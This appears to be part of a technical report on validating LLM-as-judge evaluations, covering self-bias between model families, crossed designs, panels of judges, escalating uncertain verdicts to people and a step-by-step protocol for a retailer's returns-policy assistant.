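The judge can work from a small part of the source. In a test on retrieved passages, a judge given only the three sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 and hardly affected the number of errors it found. An unrelated document was worse than no source, raising false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

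An uninformed judge does more damage when a model acts on its feedback. Kumar and colleagues had models revise answers that had to meet explicit requirements, such as a word limit. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first and 70% after feedback from a judge that had seen only the answers. When the models were simply told to revise, the share was 87%. It still fell by eight points when the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as might happen if the requirements were in a hidden system prompt.

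The theory behind the study held up less well than these comparisons. The researchers fixed 83 testable predictions before the relevant experiments and tested 81 of them, and only 32 met the standard set in advance. Most of the practical findings also come from one or two datasets. Still, giving the judge the full returns policy, the purchase date and the item's sale status takes the retailer little effort. It removes errors that both models make because they lack information, but not errors they make because they misread the policy in the same way.

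### Separate families and the crossed design

Gwiazda and colleagues describe three precautions against circularity. Their checking model assessed only qualities such as relevance and ambiguity, not whether the answer was right. They filtered out question templates on which a weaker model beat a stronger one. They also used different model families for what they call crucial roles, with Claude writing the questions and no Anthropic model among the targets.

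The separation was partial, because GPT-4o proposed the topics, checked the templates, acted as the stronger model in the filter and was one of the six target models. A filter that drops templates on which GPT-4o does worse than a smaller OpenAI model could favour GPT-4o. Any advantage was not enough to put it near the top, since it finished fifth of six. GPT-4o's check rejected 0.8% of first attempts, while the filter rejected 17.8%, so most of the screening depended on comparing two OpenAI models on just three questions per template.

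They also replaced Claude with DeepSeek as the question writer, and a panel of models gave both sets of questions similar marks for quality. They conclude that the choice of generator introduces no bias. But the panel rated the questions without seeing the data needed to answer them, and the experiment didn't compare how target models scored on the two sets.

A crossed design allows that comparison. Two generators from different families each write a test, and a judge from each family scores every target model on both tests. In this invented example, companies A and B each supply a generator, a judge and a target model, and a third target model, C, comes from an unrelated company.

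| Test written by | Scored by | Model A | Model B | Model C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 76% | 72% | 64% | +4 |
| A | B | 66% | 74% | 60% | −8 |
| B | A | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| B | B | 60% | 72% | 56% | −12 |

Model A's lead is 12 points larger with judge A than with judge B, on either test. Leniency alone wouldn't explain this, because a more lenient judge would raise all three models' scores equally and leave the last column unchanged. The effect of changing the judge depends on which model it is scoring, which statisticians call an interaction. Changing the test moves the lead by only four points, so here scoring causes more self-bias than writing the test.

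Comparing models A and B with model C helps estimate each judge's bias. On A's test, model A is 12 points ahead of model C with judge A but only six ahead with judge B, which suggests that judge A favors model A by six points. Model B is 14 points ahead of model C with judge B and eight ahead with judge A, so judge B favors model B by the same amount. Model B leads by four points when averaged over the four rows, but this average is fair only because the two biases are equal.

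The design needs twice as many answers and four times as many verdicts as one test with one judge, but no more expert labels. An interaction doesn't prove favouritism, because judge A may recognise good answers that judge B misses. Experts would have to label some of the disputed answers to tell which explanation is right. The design can't reveal an error that both families share, because that error would affect every row.

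A team with more judges can compare each judge's score for its own model with the average from the others. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of models that assess the risk of doing business with merchants, recommends leaving the judge's own score out of that average. Including it would make the bias look 20% smaller with five judges and 50% smaller with two. The other judges may still share an error or be related to the model they are scoring, so the study's claim that this removes the circularity entirely is too strong.

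### What a panel of judges can do

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends scoring the same output several times, measuring agreement with experts after correcting for chance, and comparing at least two judge models. The guidance also suggests giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that good formatting doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. This advice is sensible. Google also suggests that consensus between models can reveal declining quality without immediate human review, but that works only if the models begin to disagree.

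Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that if two judges disagree about whether an answer is right, at least one of them is wrong, so we can detect an error without an answer key. If they disagree on 15 of 100 pass/fail verdicts, they have made at least 15 mistakes between them, so at least one has an accuracy of 92.5% or less. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or both wrong every time.

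A large panel of judges can still miss many errors. In the Singapore study, Jain and colleagues had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the comments. People labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

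A majority vote estimated each model's share of valid comments, and on the worst of the six datasets it was wrong by 14.8 points. Much of the error came from missing or unreadable verdicts, and repairing some of them cut it to 4.8 points. The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. That reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

The veto gets the total nearly right because its two kinds of mistake largely cancel out. It passes 95.5% of valid comments and catches 30.9% of invalid ones. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly pass about 52, so the pass rate would be only one point too high. If half the comments were invalid, the same veto would pass 82% of all comments. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

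Their second method extends the Rogan-Gladen idea to all 14 judges at once. It estimates the error rates and true pass rates that best explain the results from all 196 combinations of judge and model, using human-labelled datasets to keep the estimates realistic. With no labelled datasets, its largest error was 15.8 points. With one, it matched the best vote, and with five, its error was 1.2 points.

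This result isn't quite comparable with the veto's, though Jain and colleagues describe it as twice as good. When the method uses five of the six datasets, only one is left to test it on, so its 1.2 is an average of errors on single datasets, while the veto's 2.8 is its largest error across all six. The datasets were also similar enough that predicting each one's share of valid comments from the average of the other five, without any judges, would have missed by only 2.3 points on average. The method improves on that, but it relies on a judge having the same error rates for every model, an assumption that failed badly in Fiedler's test.

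### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

A judge can also decline to rule when it is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a statistical guarantee for this arrangement. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method finds how confident the judge must be to meet it:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence score for each case in a human-labelled calibration set.
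2. Starting with the strictest threshold, the method takes the cases above it and calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people.
3. It lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one at which that limit is still acceptable.
4. On new cases, the judge rules only when its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise a stronger judge tries, and if none is confident enough, the case goes unjudged.

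Models' own confidence scores were too high to be much use. Jung and colleagues instead gave the judge examples labelled by five different annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from about 0.22 to 0.10 on one dataset. The retailer could similarly run its judge with five different sets of expert examples and count how often the verdicts agree.

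On chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With 500 calibration labels and a target of 85% agreement, the method judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with its 90% guarantee. Choosing the threshold by observed agreement alone met the target only slightly more than half the time.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. It still held under one realistic violation of this assumption, when the calibration answers and the test answers came from different models. The guarantee also covers only the average over confident verdicts, so a judge could be confidently wrong about every faulty sale item and still meet a 90% target if such cases are rare.

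The retailer's 50 held-out cases could support a modest guarantee. To promise 90% agreement with 90% confidence at a single threshold fixed in advance, the retailer needs 22 confident verdicts with no disagreements, or 38 with one. Labeling the cases the judge declines would take more work. If it declined 37% of the 1,000 answers, as in the chatbot test, experts would have to label 370 of them. Leaving them out would bias the pass rate, because declined cases tend to be harder. People also agreed with each other less on them (82% compared with 90%). For estimating a pass rate, labeling 200 random answers takes less work and is more informative. Sending uncertain cases to people makes more sense in daily use, when each wrong answer affects a customer.

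### A complete protocol for the retailer

The retailer needs three experts, a developer, some shop staff and a coordinator who doesn't work on the judge. The generator, judge and target model come from three different model families.

1. The experts write and label 100 cases. The coordinator groups them by policy rule and locks away 50, keeping each group together. A second expert labels the locked cases independently, and the third settles any differences.
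2. The developer fits the judge to the other 50 cases, with the policy and the order details in its prompt. When the rubric has settled, the experts recheck all 100 labels against it without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The coordinator freezes the judge's model version, prompt, settings and the program that reads its replies, and writes down which results will stop its use.
4. The experts write 20 new cases on rare or costly rules, such as the one on faulty sale items. The judge then scores these and the 50 locked cases once.
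5. The generator writes 1,000 variants of the fitting cases as questions only, so none of its labels can enter the results. Staff check that each question makes sense and contains the facts the policy requires. The coordinator mixes in 40 faulty questions to measure how many they catch, and experts decide what to do with any question that staff reject. The coordinator then removes the planted questions and freezes the set.
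6. The target model answers every question, and the coordinator freezes the answers. The judge scores them all, along with answers from a copy of the target model that has a known fault.
7. The coordinator draws four random answers from each seed family and hides the judge's verdicts and the model's name. One expert labels each of the 200 answers, and a second expert labels 50 of them again. At the Singapore rate, these 250 labels take about ten hours.
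8. Only then does the coordinator compare the experts' labels with the judge's verdicts.

The main result is the target model's pass rate, estimated with PPI++ from the 200 expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the other answers. The margin of error should be calculated from the variation between the 50 families. If the experts pass half of the sample, the retailer would report about 50%, plus or minus roughly 11 points, even if the judge passed 60% of all the answers.

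The retailer should also report the judge's raw pass rate, and its sensitivity and specificity on both the 200 answers and the locked cases. The report should also include how much the experts agreed with each other, the share of planted questions that staff caught, the number of variants removed, and the exact model used in each role.

The limits in the next table are a matter of judgment, but the retailer has to set them before it sees any results.

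| Result | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The experts' kappa with each other is below 0.61 | Clarifies the rules and relabels before testing any judge |
| The interval for the judge's specificity on the 200 answers extends below 50% | Reports only the experts' pass rate |
| The judge passes most of the bad answers in the new cases on one rule | Has people or a program check that rule |
| The model with the known fault scores no lower than the ordinary one | Stops using the judge until it finds the cause |
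| The judge's error rates clearly differ between two target models | Compares the models using expert labels for each |

If the retailer stops using the judge, it loses little precision in the headline figure, because the 200 expert labels already give a margin of about 11 points. It also loses the verdicts on the other 800 answers, which would have helped it find individual failures.

After an update, the retailer repeats only the checks that the change affects.

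| What changes | What to repeat | What the retailer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | All the answers and verdicts, and blind labels on a new random sample | The judge, the variants and the locked cases |
| Judge's model, prompt or settings | The judge's verdicts on every answer, including those experts have labelled | The expert labels, if nobody used them to choose the new judge |
| Generator | Nothing, unless it writes new variants | Everything |
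| Returns policy | Labels on the affected cases, then fitting, freezing and testing | Labels on the unaffected cases |

Checking a new judge is cheap because the expert labels belong to the answers, not to the judge that first scored them.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name, so the retailer should rerun the judge on the 200 labelled answers once a month. If more verdicts change than changed between two runs of the original judge, the retailer should treat the judge as a new one.
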